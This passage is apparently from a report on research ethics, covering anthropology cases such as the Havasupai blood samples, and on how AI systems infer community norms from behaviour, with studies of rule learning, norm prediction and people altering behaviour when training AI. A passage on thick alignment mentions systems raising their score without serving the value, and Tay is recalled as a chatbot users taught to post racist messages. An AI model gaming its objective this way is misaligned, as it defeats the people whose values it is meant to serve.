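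The injunction came too late to keep the secrets. Crikey reports that about 2,000 copies had sold before the publisher withdrew the book. The order also covered only the Northern Territory, although Pitjantjatjara land extends into South Australia and Western Australia. At least 70 Australian libraries still list the book, and Crikey's writer found a copy on sale in Adelaide for $500.

The case may have done more good as a precedent. According to a summary from the Network of Concerned Historians, the Council's lawyers cited it in a later case about slides of Pitjantjatjara religious traditions. That court ordered the holders to hand over the slides, and Council representatives picked out the ones with secret material. Slides in one collection are much easier to recover than copies of a printed book.

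### Blood given for one purpose

The Havasupai live in the Grand Canyon in Arizona and have a very high rate of diabetes. In 1990 researchers from Arizona State University began taking blood from members of the tribe, who understood that the blood was for diabetes research. John Martin, an anthropologist whom the Havasupai had known for decades, helped set up the project. The diabetes research found no useful genetic link, and researchers then used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the migration of the tribe's ancestors from Asia. The tribe learned of this in 2003, when one of its members, Carletta Tilousi, attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university and asked whether anyone had given permission to use the blood.

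The university had an argument that the consent form covered the later research, because it mentioned behavioural and medical disorders, which is much broader than diabetes. But tribe members had agreed to what somebody told them face to face, and English was a second language for many of them. In 2010 the university agreed to return the blood and pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the form had covered the later research.

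Removing the donors' names would not have prevented the harm, and individual consent is a poor safeguard when a finding concerns a group. A paper about inbreeding among the Havasupai affects all of them, including those who gave no blood. The research on migration contradicted the tribe's account of its origin in the canyon, and some Havasupai worried that it could weaken their claim to the land.

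Other peoples have had experiences similar to that of the Havasupai. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* describes how a researcher collected 833 vials of blood from the Nuu-chah-nulth of British Columbia in 1985 to look for a genetic cause of arthritis. He found none and took the blood to a new job in Utah, and it was later used for research the tribe had not approved. American laboratories also kept Yanomami blood collected by Neel's expeditions. Many Yanomami object to the use of blood from people who have died, and in 2015 they got back more than 2,600 vials and buried the contents.

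### Anthropologists with an army

In 2007 the US Army began attaching social scientists to combat brigades in Afghanistan and Iraq, in a programme called the Human Terrain System. Its teams asked residents about local leaders, quarrels and needs, and advised commanders. The anthropologist Montgomery McFate, who helped design it, argued that soldiers who understood the population would kill fewer people. One commander in Afghanistan said his brigade's combat operations had fallen by 60% since its team arrived, but a before-and-after figure from a single brigade cannot show that the team caused the fall.

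The AAA's executive board condemned the programme in October 2007. The board argued that people can hardly feel free to refuse an interview when the interviewer arrives with armed soldiers, and that commanders could use the answers to choose targets. It also warned that people elsewhere would suspect other anthropologists of working for the military. A commission of the AAA reached similar conclusions in 2009. The Army ended the programme in 2014, by which time three of its social scientists had died from attacks.

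Outsiders would have a hard time finding out whether anyone in Afghanistan or Iraq died because of what they told a team, since they would need military records. But the AAA's objection does not depend on such a case. An ethnographer who promises not to harm her informants has to be able to decide what happens to her notes, and here the Army decided. McFate could answer that the brigades would have fought anyway, with worse information. That may be true, but it would be a better reason to teach soldiers about the places they occupy than to interview the residents.

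Funding can create a similar problem indirectly. *Ethics in social research, its absences, urgencies, and possibilities* discusses a project that mapped Indigenous land in Mexico between 2005 and 2008 with funds from the US Department of Defense. It accuses the project of concealing who funded it and where the data went. The geographers in charge have denied this. The paper also notes criticism of the AAA and its Mexican counterpart for not intervening.

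### Rules that answer these failures

The AAA adopted its first full statement of ethics in 1971, after a dispute over anthropologists' involvement in counterinsurgency in Thailand. It put anthropologists' responsibility to the people they study first and rejected secret research. The 2012 version starts with "do no harm" and also calls for openness about a project's purpose and sponsors, informed consent, and accessible results. These principles apply directly to work like the Human Terrain System. Their weakness is enforcement, because the AAA's policy was not to judge complaints of unethical behaviour. The El Dorado inquiry shows what can happen when an association judges such complaints without a procedure for doing so.

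Some of the people researchers study have written their own rules for research. San groups in South Africa published the San Code of Research Ethics in 2017. One of their grievances concerned a 2010 paper on the genomes of several southern Africans, including four San men. The researchers had the individuals' consent, but San leaders complained that nobody had consulted them and that some of the published language was insulting. The code has five headings: respect, honesty, justice and fairness, care, and process. In it, the San ask researchers to explain themselves in plain language, report back as promised, bring some benefit, and go through the San's own approval process. The code is not a law, but the San can refuse to cooperate, and they raise the possibility in the code of publishing a blacklist of unethical researchers.

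The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, address the reuse of data. Funders and journals had been urging scientists to make data as easy to find and reuse as possible, which for Indigenous communities could mean a repeat of the Havasupai case on a larger scale. Under CARE, the community keeps a say over each new use, which could include training an AI system. This works only if the data carry a record of where they came from and on what terms. In 2025 the engineering association IEEE published a recommended practice for keeping such records.

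A simpler protection is to ask first. In *Janet Chernela Interview with Davi Kopenawa*, Kopenawa, a Yanomami leader from Brazil, says that anthropologists should talk to the people, make friends and get the headman's permission before they enter. But people who give permission at the start haven't seen how they will be portrayed, so some communities also review drafts. In Kahnawà:ke, a Mohawk community near Montreal, a diabetes prevention project adopted a code of ethics in the 1990s that requires researchers to discuss their results with the community before publication. If the two sides can't agree on an interpretation, neither can block publication, but whichever side publishes must invite the other to add its own interpretation.

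The anthropologist Audra Simpson, a Mohawk from Kahnawà:ke, goes further by treating silences as findings. In a 2007 article on *ethnographic refusal* and her later book *Mohawk Interruptus*, she describes interviews about who counts as a member of the community, a painful subject there. At certain points people declined to say more, and at others she chose not to write down what she knew, because outsiders could use it against Mohawk claims to govern themselves. She counts these silences as findings because what people will not explain to a stranger reveals something about what they are protecting. Mountford could likewise have reported that the Pitjantjatjara keep certain rituals secret, and from whom, without revealing the rituals themselves.

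### Who speaks for the community?

Sherry Ortner used the phrase "ethnographic refusal" in 1995, before Simpson's article, to criticize scholars who wrote about oppressed groups' resistance but left out the conflicts inside those groups. Her criticism also applies to community control, because the people who approve a draft or guard a secret are often those with the most influence. They may have their own reasons for keeping something quiet.

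Simpson's own community shows that the worry is reasonable. Kahnawà:ke had a rule that members who married non-Natives lost the right to live there. Several residents sued, and in 2018 a Quebec court found that the rule discriminated against them. Simpson had written openly about the dispute. But if the council had held a veto over research on membership, it could have blocked an account of how the rule affected the people it pushed out. The Mountford injunction is a harder case, because it upheld a rule that keeps knowledge from women, and the court heard no dissenting Pitjantjatjara. (Women in the region also have rituals that men may not see, so the secrecy runs in both directions.)

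The Yanomami also disagreed among themselves. Kopenawa told the AAA's task force that Chagnon had paid people to kill one another, an accusation Dreger calls outrageous. But elected leaders of Yanomami communities had issued a statement supporting Chagnon and Neel, which the task force failed to consider, according to the 2005 resolution. An outsider who wants to follow a community's wishes may first have to decide which of its members to believe.

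Community control can also stop research altogether. *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction* reports an argument by Elizabeth Weiss and James Springer about the American law that lets tribes reclaim ancestral remains. They object that, in practice, religious tradition can count as decisive evidence of who the ancestors were, and scientists may then lose the chance to test the claim. That would be a real loss, and Chagnon's warning about concealment also applies. If a community could delete every unwelcome finding, readers would have little reason to trust the favourable ones.

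The case for a veto is strongest for things that people shared in confidence or gave for a stated purpose, such as secret rituals and blood, because the researcher has made a promise. It is much weaker for an ethnographer's interpretation of what they saw, and weakest for evidence that leaders are abusing their own people. For interpretations, a right of reply like the one at Kahnawà:ke seems better. It would have let Chagnon's Yanomami critics and supporters respond beside his claims, so that readers could compare them. It wouldn't have helped much with newspapers, which rarely print a reply at the same length.

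### Peoples who avoid contact

All these protections depend on being able to ask people for consent. Some groups, mostly in the Amazon and New Guinea, avoid all outsiders, and nobody can ask them without ending their isolation. Contact can also kill them, because they have little immunity to diseases such as influenza and measles. More than half of the Nahua of Peru died within a few years after loggers reached them in 1984. Brazil used to send expeditions to attract such groups with gifts. In 1987 it switched to a no-contact policy, under which officials protect the groups' land and approach them only in an emergency.

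The anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert Walker challenged this policy in *Science* in 2015. They argued that isolated populations are often too small to survive in the long run, and that miners, loggers and drug traffickers will reach most of them anyway. Such accidental contact is the most dangerous kind because no doctor is present. They proposed that governments make planned contact, with interpreters and a medical team that stays long enough to deal with repeated infections. Hill also thinks these groups mostly hide because they fear being killed or enslaved, as many of their ancestors were, and not simply because they prefer isolation. According to him, people who later accept contact often say they had wanted to trade.

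Survival International called the proposal dangerous. Stephen Corry, then its director, replied that these peoples do well where governments keep invaders out. He argued that nobody has the right to make the decision for them, and that calling contact inevitable helps those who want to open up the forest. Governments had also promised medical care before and failed to deliver it.

One contact in 2014 gives some support to each side. Young people from an isolated group approached a village in the Brazilian state of Acre and caught influenza. A government medical team treated them and they recovered, so prompt care can work. But they had made the contact themselves, and they reported that outsiders had attacked their people and burned their houses. Better protection of the land is meant to prevent such attacks.

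Hill and Walker are probably right that planned contact is safer than accidental contact. But planned contact and no contact both require a government willing to spend money for decades on a few hundred people in a remote forest. A government that cannot keep loggers out is unlikely to keep a good clinic running. With no contact, a government can at least change its mind later, which it cannot do after contact has caused an epidemic.

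The legal case for no contact has mostly grown stronger recently, but the threats to isolated groups remain. In a judgment published in March 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Ecuador responsible for failing to protect the Tagaeri and Taromenane, two isolated groups related to the Waorani, and treated their isolation as a choice that the state must respect. In the same month, Indian police arrested an American who had landed on North Sentinel Island and left a coconut and a can of cola on the beach. The island's inhabitants are known for driving strangers away. That October, the campaign group Survival International reported that there were at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries and warned that half could disappear within ten years if governments do not act. Nobody can check that forecast closely without visiting the groups.

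Hill's point about fear is still a problem for both sides. A group that shoots arrows at boats may value its isolation, or it may want steel tools but expect to be murdered, and outsiders watching from a distance could not easily tell which. Even so, they can see that the group wants them to leave now. If the reason is fear, some groups might make the first approach themselves once violent intruders have been kept out for long enough.

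## Do AI systems infer a community's norms or only copy its behaviour?

Outsiders who watch an isolated group from a distance can see what it does but not why, and AI systems that learn from records of human behaviour are often in the same position. A system can reproduce what a community does without inferring why people do it or whether anyone would object if they stopped. While circumstances stay the same, people may not notice whether a system has inferred the norms or only copied the behaviour. The difference matters when the system encounters a case that its examples did not cover and has to decide which parts of the behaviour to keep.

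### Goals and ways of pursuing them

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring the goals that would explain observed behaviour. Researchers express the goals as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. They usually assume that people pick the actions with the highest long-run reward, apart from random slips. But people also err in consistent ways, and researchers who allow only for random slips will mistake a consistent error for a goal. For example, they will infer that someone who means to save money but never does doesn't care about saving.

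Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much an observer could learn without assuming anything about people's rationality. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is everything that turns goals into behaviour, including biases. If π is what the person would do in every situation, then p(R) = π. The observer knows π and wants to find R.

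The first result is that every reward function fits every behaviour. The proof pairs any reward function with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person's goals are. Two other pairs fit just as well. In one, the person's only goal at each moment is to do what she then does. In the other, her goal is to avoid doing it, but her planner always picks the action she likes least. More observation cannot help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows everything she would do. An AI system that acted on a wrong guess about her goals could do serious damage. Whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function that fits the behaviour is at least half the worst possible.

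When several explanations fit, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue that preferring simple pairs favours the wrong answers. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate π, so it can't be much simpler than π. The odd pairs consist of π and a few extra lines, so they are close to that minimum. A realistic account of a person with several goals, a poor memory and a tendency to procrastinate is longer. Reversing both the person's goals and the way they pursue them also gives an account that predicts the same behaviour and is almost the same length.

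This part of the argument depends on which programming languages count as reasonable, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it semi-formal. But their conclusion seems right that an observer needs assumptions that the behaviour does not supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and point out that people must share many of them, since people often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. (Davidson's principle of charity plays a similar role in interpreting speech.) A language model has more information than the observer in the theorem, because it was trained on a great deal of what people write about each other's motives. However, it may apply the assumptions of the people who write most to a community that doesn't share them.

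### A guest who leaves food on the plate

Suppose a guest leaves a third of his dinner. He may be full, he may dislike the dish, or he may be following a rule that polite guests leave something. Each explanation pairs a goal with a way of acting on it, and each predicts the same plate. Other observations could separate them. (For simplicity, the table assumes that no rule exists unless the guest is following one.)

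| Explanation | He eats the same dish alone and hungry | The same host serves a different dish | Another guest clears her plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is full | He clears the plate | It depends on his appetite | Nobody reacts |
| He dislikes the dish | He leaves some | He clears the plate | Nobody reacts |
| He is being polite | He clears the plate | He leaves some | The host's family disapproves |

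The first two tests are about this guest, and the third is about the community. Suppose an observer initially considers the three explanations equally likely. Then another guest clears her plate, and the host's family goes quiet. Suppose the family would go quiet 60% of the time if there is a rule and 5% of the time if there isn't. The silence is then twelve times as likely under the rule, so the probability of a rule rises from one third to 12/14, or about 86%. A second, independent silence would raise it to nearly 99%.

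Sanctions are therefore very informative, but people rarely explain what a sanction is for. The woman who cleared her plate may also have arrived late and asked what the fish cost. To find out which of these caused the silence, the observer needs guests who did only one of them, or somebody willing to explain. Reading silence as disapproval is also a normative assumption, since a family could in principle fall silent from delight. As with the villager at the funeral, even a well-established rule does not show which value lies behind it.

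### A newcomer that has to guess the rule

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models have *normative competence*, the ability to work out from interaction which behaviours a community enforces. It uses 48 arbitrary rules so that models cannot answer from what they learned in training. Some concern format, such as including a smiley face, writing exactly three paragraphs or ending with "(end)". Others use invented words, such as "plok" instead of "therefore". Human groups also have many arbitrary rules, such as those about dress and greetings, and enforce them seriously.

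In each run, two AI agents that enforce the rule discuss 50 difficult multiple-choice questions with a newcomer that has not been told the rule. They share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its last message followed the rule, and otherwise reply "No response." The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and the established agents are copies of GPT-5 nano, a small but more capable OpenAI model. The newcomer gets more questions right when the others share their reasoning, so learning the rule would improve its score. At first it mostly watches the other two, and by the end it always takes part.

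With a memory of its last ten debates and no other help, the newcomer hardly ever learned the rule. It answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly, far fewer than when the others shared their reasoning unconditionally. Using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, as the newcomer did not solve the problem. However, the instructions in this condition only told the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if others avoided it, without mentioning that the group might have rules. The models evidently did not infer on their own that a hidden rule existed, which is a real gap, but they might have found it if told to look.

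Wynn and colleagues then added *normative modules*, components that rewrite the newcomer's draft before the others see it. The simplest, Direct Edit, makes the draft resemble past conversations. Infer + Edit writes down an inferred group rule before editing the draft. The Contrastive module compares accepted messages with rejected ones, and the Theory of Mind module keeps updating an estimate of what each agent believes the rule is. The modules ran on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 nano. Gemma has about eight times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) as the newcomer, but all three models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

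The modules helped a great deal, but how much depended on the model and the design. The newcomer followed the rule about 69% of the time on average when Gemma 4 31B ran the module, and about 35% with either GPT-5 nano or Qwen3 8B. Direct Edit had the best average of the four designs, at 61%. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. With Qwen3 8B, having the Theory of Mind module also reason about what the agents thought the newcomer knew added about one percentage point.

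Some of the differences are hard to explain if the models understand the rules. When a rule required messages to begin with an invented word, Qwen3 8B using Direct Edit complied 62% of the time for "gramblix" but less than 2% of the time for the equally meaningless "zorbax". Other failures probably come from poor execution, since a small model may infer that it has to use the word "true" exactly twice and still miscount. The Contrastive module's editing step also had instructions to write plain text without special characters, although about a third of the rules require a symbol or an emoji.

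A second experiment gave individual agents quirks that nobody enforced, to test whether the modules could distinguish these from the rule. If the rule was to include a smiley face, one agent might also write in lower case and another might overuse exclamation marks. Copying such quirks is a form of *over-imitation*, which means copying behaviour that serves no purpose and that no norm requires. Modules that followed the rule better also copied more quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the rule. In one case, the Theory of Mind module correctly found that the rule was to include a lightning symbol, but it also listed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as requirements.

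Copying one agent's quirk is hardly a failure for Direct Edit, because its instructions ask it to match the patterns in the transcripts. The other results are more informative. The Theory of Mind module was instructed to look for what *every* established agent does and the newcomer doesn't, which should rule out one agent's quirk. Yet both it and the Contrastive module, the two designs that focus most on sanctions, still copied the quirk, though less than Infer + Edit did.

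Copying everything is reasonable when it has no drawback. A newcomer that adopts the smiley, the lower case and the exclamation marks gets in without needing to learn which one mattered. Wynn and colleagues therefore made it harder to copy everything. They limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and the modules about the limit, and gave the agents long-winded quirks such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Accuracy and rule-following fell steeply with nearly all the modules, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. They conclude that the models kept copying and ran out of space. This is the most likely explanation, though transcripts full of sonnets may also have made the rule harder to spot.

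Children copy pointless actions too, but Wynn and colleagues cite research suggesting that they do so because they take the actions to be norms, the way one is supposed to do things. Children are also selective. Stefanie Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that preschoolers copied fewer needless actions when copying led to a material loss. The comparison is only suggestive, because Wynn and colleagues did not test children on the debate task, and a child watching an adult also sees gestures and glances that a transcript leaves out.

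The experiments are decent evidence that these models, set up in these ways, copy more than they infer. They provide little evidence about what the strongest models could do with good instructions. None of the modules deliberately experimented. A newcomer could drop one habit at a time and see whether the group still responded, much as Malinowski learned from his own breaches of etiquette. Wynn and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a system works out whether the group would still have rejected a message without a particular feature.

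### Norms that people have already written down

Language models do much better with familiar norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate 37 acts are in 15 situations. Each person rated 50 of the 555 combinations, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview, on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for every combination, and its estimates were closer to the averages than any individual's ratings were. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were each more accurate than at least 96% of the participants.

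The comparison was somewhat unfair to the people, because GPT-4.5 had to predict the average rating while each person gave their own opinion. Someone who dislikes swearing in bars may know that most people don't mind it. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take the shared standard to be. That is plausible, but they did not test it by asking people to predict the average too. Still, GPT-4.5's predictions were off by less than 0.7 points on average, so it clearly has a lot of information about American norms.

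GPT-4.5 would count as a very competent informant under the consensus model that anthropologists use to weigh informants. But AI models tend to make the same mistakes, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60, so asking several of them is not equivalent to asking several independent informants. For example, GPT-4.5 rated the acceptability of reading in church at 2.7, while people rated it at 6.4, probably because people were thinking of hymns and scripture. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low. All four models rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did, perhaps because couples often kiss there in films and novels.

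*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) extended the comparison to 90 societies, where more than 25,000 people had rated 150 scenarios. All four models tested underestimated the differences between societies, which were on average less than half as large in the models' estimates as in the survey. The models were also bad at telling which societies were stricter about a given act. For the average scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33.

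The models did best on kissing and flirting, and poorly on ordinary acts such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about differences in what they find vulgar, which would give models more to learn from. Prompting in the local language helped a little, but no model reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, the answers were usually closest to those the model gave for the United States. Most of the survey's respondents were students, who don't perfectly represent their societies, but asking GPT-5 to predict students' answers instead hardly improved its accuracy.

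Models also seem to be poor at predicting how people enforce norms. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compares people's reactions to norm violations with models' predictions. The models predicted more punishment and intervention, whereas people preferred restraint. Models with openly available weights overpredicted onlookers' anger by up to 27% and their disgust by up to 16%. This could distort what a system learns from sanctions, because a system that predicts open reproach may treat a family's disapproving silence as acceptance.

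Predicting familiar norms and learning new ones are different abilities. Americans have described church manners in novels, etiquette columns and complaints, so a model can answer questions about them from what it has read. But nobody has written down that one group expects people to say "plok" instead of "therefore", so a newcomer has to learn this by noticing who gets an answer. Most real communities probably fall between these two cases. A new employee at a law firm may know a lot about offices and still have to learn that nobody in this one emails the senior partner after six. General knowledge helps newcomers guess the local rules, but it misleads them where those rules differ from the usual ones.

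### Learning from what a community lets stand

Most online communities will never have the money, or the wish, to rate thousands of AI answers. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose learning from what members already accept. Their method turns every reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For a new post, it finds the most similar earlier posts (150 in the main tests) and looks at the replies they received. It then scores a candidate reply *x* by how many of those replies lie near it:

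score(*x*) = the average of K(*x*, *y*) over the nearby posts' replies *y*

Here K is 1 for identical replies and falls towards 0 as they grow less alike. The method treats the higher-scoring of two candidates as the one the community prefers. It then trains a language model on many such pairs, as if people had rated them.

On seven Reddit forums, the method was tested on pairs of replies where votes showed which one members preferred. It gave the preferred reply the higher score 57% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 65% to 80% for a model trained on human preferences. It also tended to do better where voters agreed more strongly. The scores therefore track members' preferences to some extent, but they were based on replies that voters had ranked lower as well as higher, so they measured how typical a reply was for the forum. A typical reply may reflect only a regularity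 in behaviour, not a norm that members enforce.

Gerard and Volkova then applied the method to eating-disorder support groups and to Russian-language communities that document conflict, where nobody had collected ratings. In roughly 54% to 58% of comparisons, AI judges preferred the resulting model's replies to those of a model trained only to imitate the same communities. This is a small gain, and the judges were choosing the more relevant and authentic reply, not the one that would do more good. The signals of acceptance are also ambiguous, because on some platforms they included replies, which can be rebukes.

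Silence is even harder to interpret, because members who don't object to a post may approve of it, or they may dislike it but fear the moderators or the regulars. The people who would have objected may also have left. Suppose 40 of a forum's 100 members hate jokes about other members' weight. Three complain and get mocked, 25 leave, and 12 keep quiet. The other 60 go on upvoting the jokes, and few objections are recorded after that. A method that learns from what persists would classify such jokes as welcome in this community.

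Telling approval, fear and absence apart requires evidence from outside the record, such as an anonymous poll or interviews with people who left. Looking at how the group treated the three who complained would also help. Primatologists face a similar problem with shy baboons, which are missing from notes taken at close range.

Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that acceptance is not endorsement, that their method misses the views of silent and departed members, and that organised voters could manipulate the signal. They prepared the eating-disorder data with clinical experts, and describe the method as an analytical tool, not yet ready for deployment. Using it for analysis seems right, because it could help describe what a forum tolerates. A chatbot that adopted the same patterns in an eating-disorder group might repeat the talk that makes members ill.

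### Thick alignment and its cost

Several researchers argue that more behavioural data will not help unless developers also find out what the behaviour means. In 2024 the sociologist Alondra Nelson called for "thick alignment", which would study context closely, as in Geertz's thick description, to understand how values arise and what they signify. Schmer-Galunder develops the idea, objecting to inferring values from behaviour without its context. She also objects to treating the result as a target to maximise, because a system will find ways to raise its score without serving the value. She proposes giving affected communities the authority to interpret their own practices, protecting some things from optimisation altogether, and making developers accountable to later generations. The last two proposals are harder to turn into engineering than the first.

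In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) are more specific about what systems should record. They want to align AI systems together with the companies, markets and regulators around them. At present, they argue, a user's wish for meaningful connection is reduced to "engagement" in a recommender system and then to revenue in a market, losing some of its meaning at each step. They object that a ranking of preferences, a common way of representing values, contains no reasons, and that a written principle such as "be helpful", another common way, leaves its meaning in a new case unclear. They propose *thick models of value*, which would have enough structure to include the reasons and the social meaning.

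A preference ranking would record that the guest at dinner prefers leaving food to clearing his plate, and a written principle might be to act as a polite guest. A thick model might record that he cares whether the host feels generous. A system could infer from this that he need not leave food when he eats at home.

In Edelman and colleagues' main example, a chatbot interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, and tries to get past slogans like "pro-life" and "pro-choice". The interview in effect supplies the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer needs, but somebody still has to choose them. Edelman and colleagues class "follow Biblical teachings" as an ideological statement, though for some believers it is the value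 that matters most, and an ethnographer would want to record it in the believers' own terms. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) held workshops in South Asia to study how people interpret AI-generated images of their own cultures, and used what they learned to develop a way of evaluating such images. A conventional test might check whether a picture of a Bengali wedding contains a sari. A thick evaluation would ask people who know such weddings what the picture implies about them, and let them help decide what to measure. For a similar reason, *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) recommends ethnographic study of how people use chatbots. A model could answer 90% of questions about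 a culture correctly and still miss what a user's level of formality conveys.

Fieldwork is slow, and Schmer-Galunder herself calls it "impractical" as a method for AI. She estimates that an anthropologist spends one to three years immersed in one culture. At that rate, the 90 societies in the norms survey would take 90 to 270 years of fieldwork, and each contains many communities that disagree with one another. Some norms would change before the researchers finished. Orlowski and colleagues answer that developers should align a model with a specific context rather than a whole culture, just as social scientists study one setting at a time.

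That answer is sensible for a hospital that wants a chatbot for its own patients, but weak for a company whose chatbot is for everybody. Such a company could use cheap methods to decide where to use expensive ones. The survey already shows where models' estimates are furthest off, and a few months of fieldwork in some of those places could reveal what the ratings leave out. Having language models write thick descriptions in bulk, as Kommers and colleagues propose, would cost less than fieldwork, but the models might draw on the same patchy knowledge that makes their estimates for different societies too similar.

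It is also unclear how much better the thick methods work. A fair test would be to build one system from ratings and another with the help of fieldwork, let members of the community use both, and count how often each breaks a rule they care about. Most of the thick proposals are still too early for such a test.

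## Do people change when an AI system learns from them?

People may act differently when they know that an AI system is learning from them, much as families in Bangladesh used more soap when an observer sat in the house. The system then gets a distorted record of their values, even though those values haven't changed. Using the system may also gradually change people's habits and values, even if they forget that it is learning from them. Developers who collect ratings, choices or interviews usually assume that values stay the same while the system learns them. If the system does change its users, its record may be accurate, but it describes people the system has helped to shape.

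### Giving up money to teach an AI system

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, where refusing an unfair split leaves both players with nothing, to study whether people act differently when an AI learns from them. They ran five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a summary from their university, WashU. Participants who were told that their choices would train an AI to propose splits refused more unfair offers than the others, at a cost to themselves, whether or not they could benefit from the training. The researchers later invited everyone to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time. Those who had trained one before still refused more unfair offers, which the team interprets as a new habit.

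An earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), describes the method in more detail. In its first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from an AI system and half from other people, but the source made no significant difference. In every round, the training group saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". This group refused more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did, but about as many of the higher offers.

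These participants expected to face the AI system in a later session with bigger bonuses, so they may have refused unfair offers to get better ones for themselves then. In a second experiment, with more than 300 people, the team told some of them that only other participants would face the system. This group refused unfair offers about as often as people who were training the system for themselves. According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, the result was similar when the team said that nobody in the study would face the system.

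That last result suggests that concern for future players isn't the whole explanation. The webcam picture may have made people feel watched, which could make them act more fairly even if no system was learning. A control group shown the same picture without any mention of training would help separate the two effects. Being fair also cost very little. The team paid out only one randomly chosen round, at 5% of its value, so refusing a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round came up and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher.

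*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) investigated how much people deliberate. This time the AI system would learn to respond to offers, including offers that some of the participants would make in a follow-up session. Participants who wanted the most money should have accepted low offers, which paid them at once and taught the system to accept low offers from them later. Participants refused unfair offers anyway, and the team concluded that they were relying more on intuition. But someone who had thought hard and decided that fairness mattered more than a few cents would also refuse, so the design can't distinguish quick decisions from slow ones, though it can distinguish fairness from self-interest. The team did not ask participants in the 2024 experiments the reasons for their choices, and Kool told WashU that those participants might not have been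 thinking about future consequences at all.

People can also teach a system to behave badly. In 2016 Twitter users deliberately sent racist and antisemitic messages to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours of its release.

Most people who generate training data probably give it much less thought. In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool let some participants choose whether to contribute to training and whether to read how a system would use their choices. Most agreed to contribute, and most didn't read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading it acted like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read it refused unfair offers more often. The readers may have cared more about fairness to begin with, since they chose to read. Still, this suggests that ordinary training data mix the choices of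 a few people who are trying to teach the system with those of many who aren't. People also seem to overlook training at home. In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), people with smart heating understood that it learned from their adjustments, but some forgot this when they turned the temperature up, including one who said, "I haven't really thought about that."

People who object to the training can stop contributing. In August 2020 Unsplash, a stock photography site, released 25,000 users' images for uses that included training commercial AI systems. In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) compared photographers whose images were in the release with others on the site. The affected photographers left at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40%. Professionals cut back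 more than amateurs. The two groups were not identical, because Unsplash had picked curated nature photographs. But the team was able to check Instagram for a subsample and found no similar drop there, so a general loss of interest in photography is an unlikely explanation. A system trained on later uploads would therefore learn more from people who don't mind or haven't noticed.

### Which behaviour should the system learn from?

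If people reject unfair offers more often when they think they are teaching an AI system, the developer has to decide whether that behaviour is better evidence of their values than how they usually act.

There is a good argument that people's choices are better evidence of their values when they know an AI system is learning from them. Everyday choices mix values with hurry, temptation and habit, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone is not enough to separate them. Someone who expects a machine to repeat her choice with strangers has a reason to ask what she would want as a general practice. Her answer may tell the developer which of her own choices she stands behind. But she may only be doing what she thinks a decent person is expected to do in front of an audience, as some of the soap users probably were. The system would then learn a norm that people profess and overestimate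 how closely they follow it.

The persistence that Treiman and colleagues found is evidence against mere performance, because people should stop performing when the audience leaves. But people may also have refused the second time to stay consistent with the first, or because the training had changed how much they minded an unfair split. Learning someone else's preferences can have that effect. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, participants learned to match the preferences of a "teacher" who rejected unequal splits, including ones that favoured the person deciding, and afterwards they rejected more such splits themselves. If training an AI system has a similar effect, a session meant to measure people's values may also change them.

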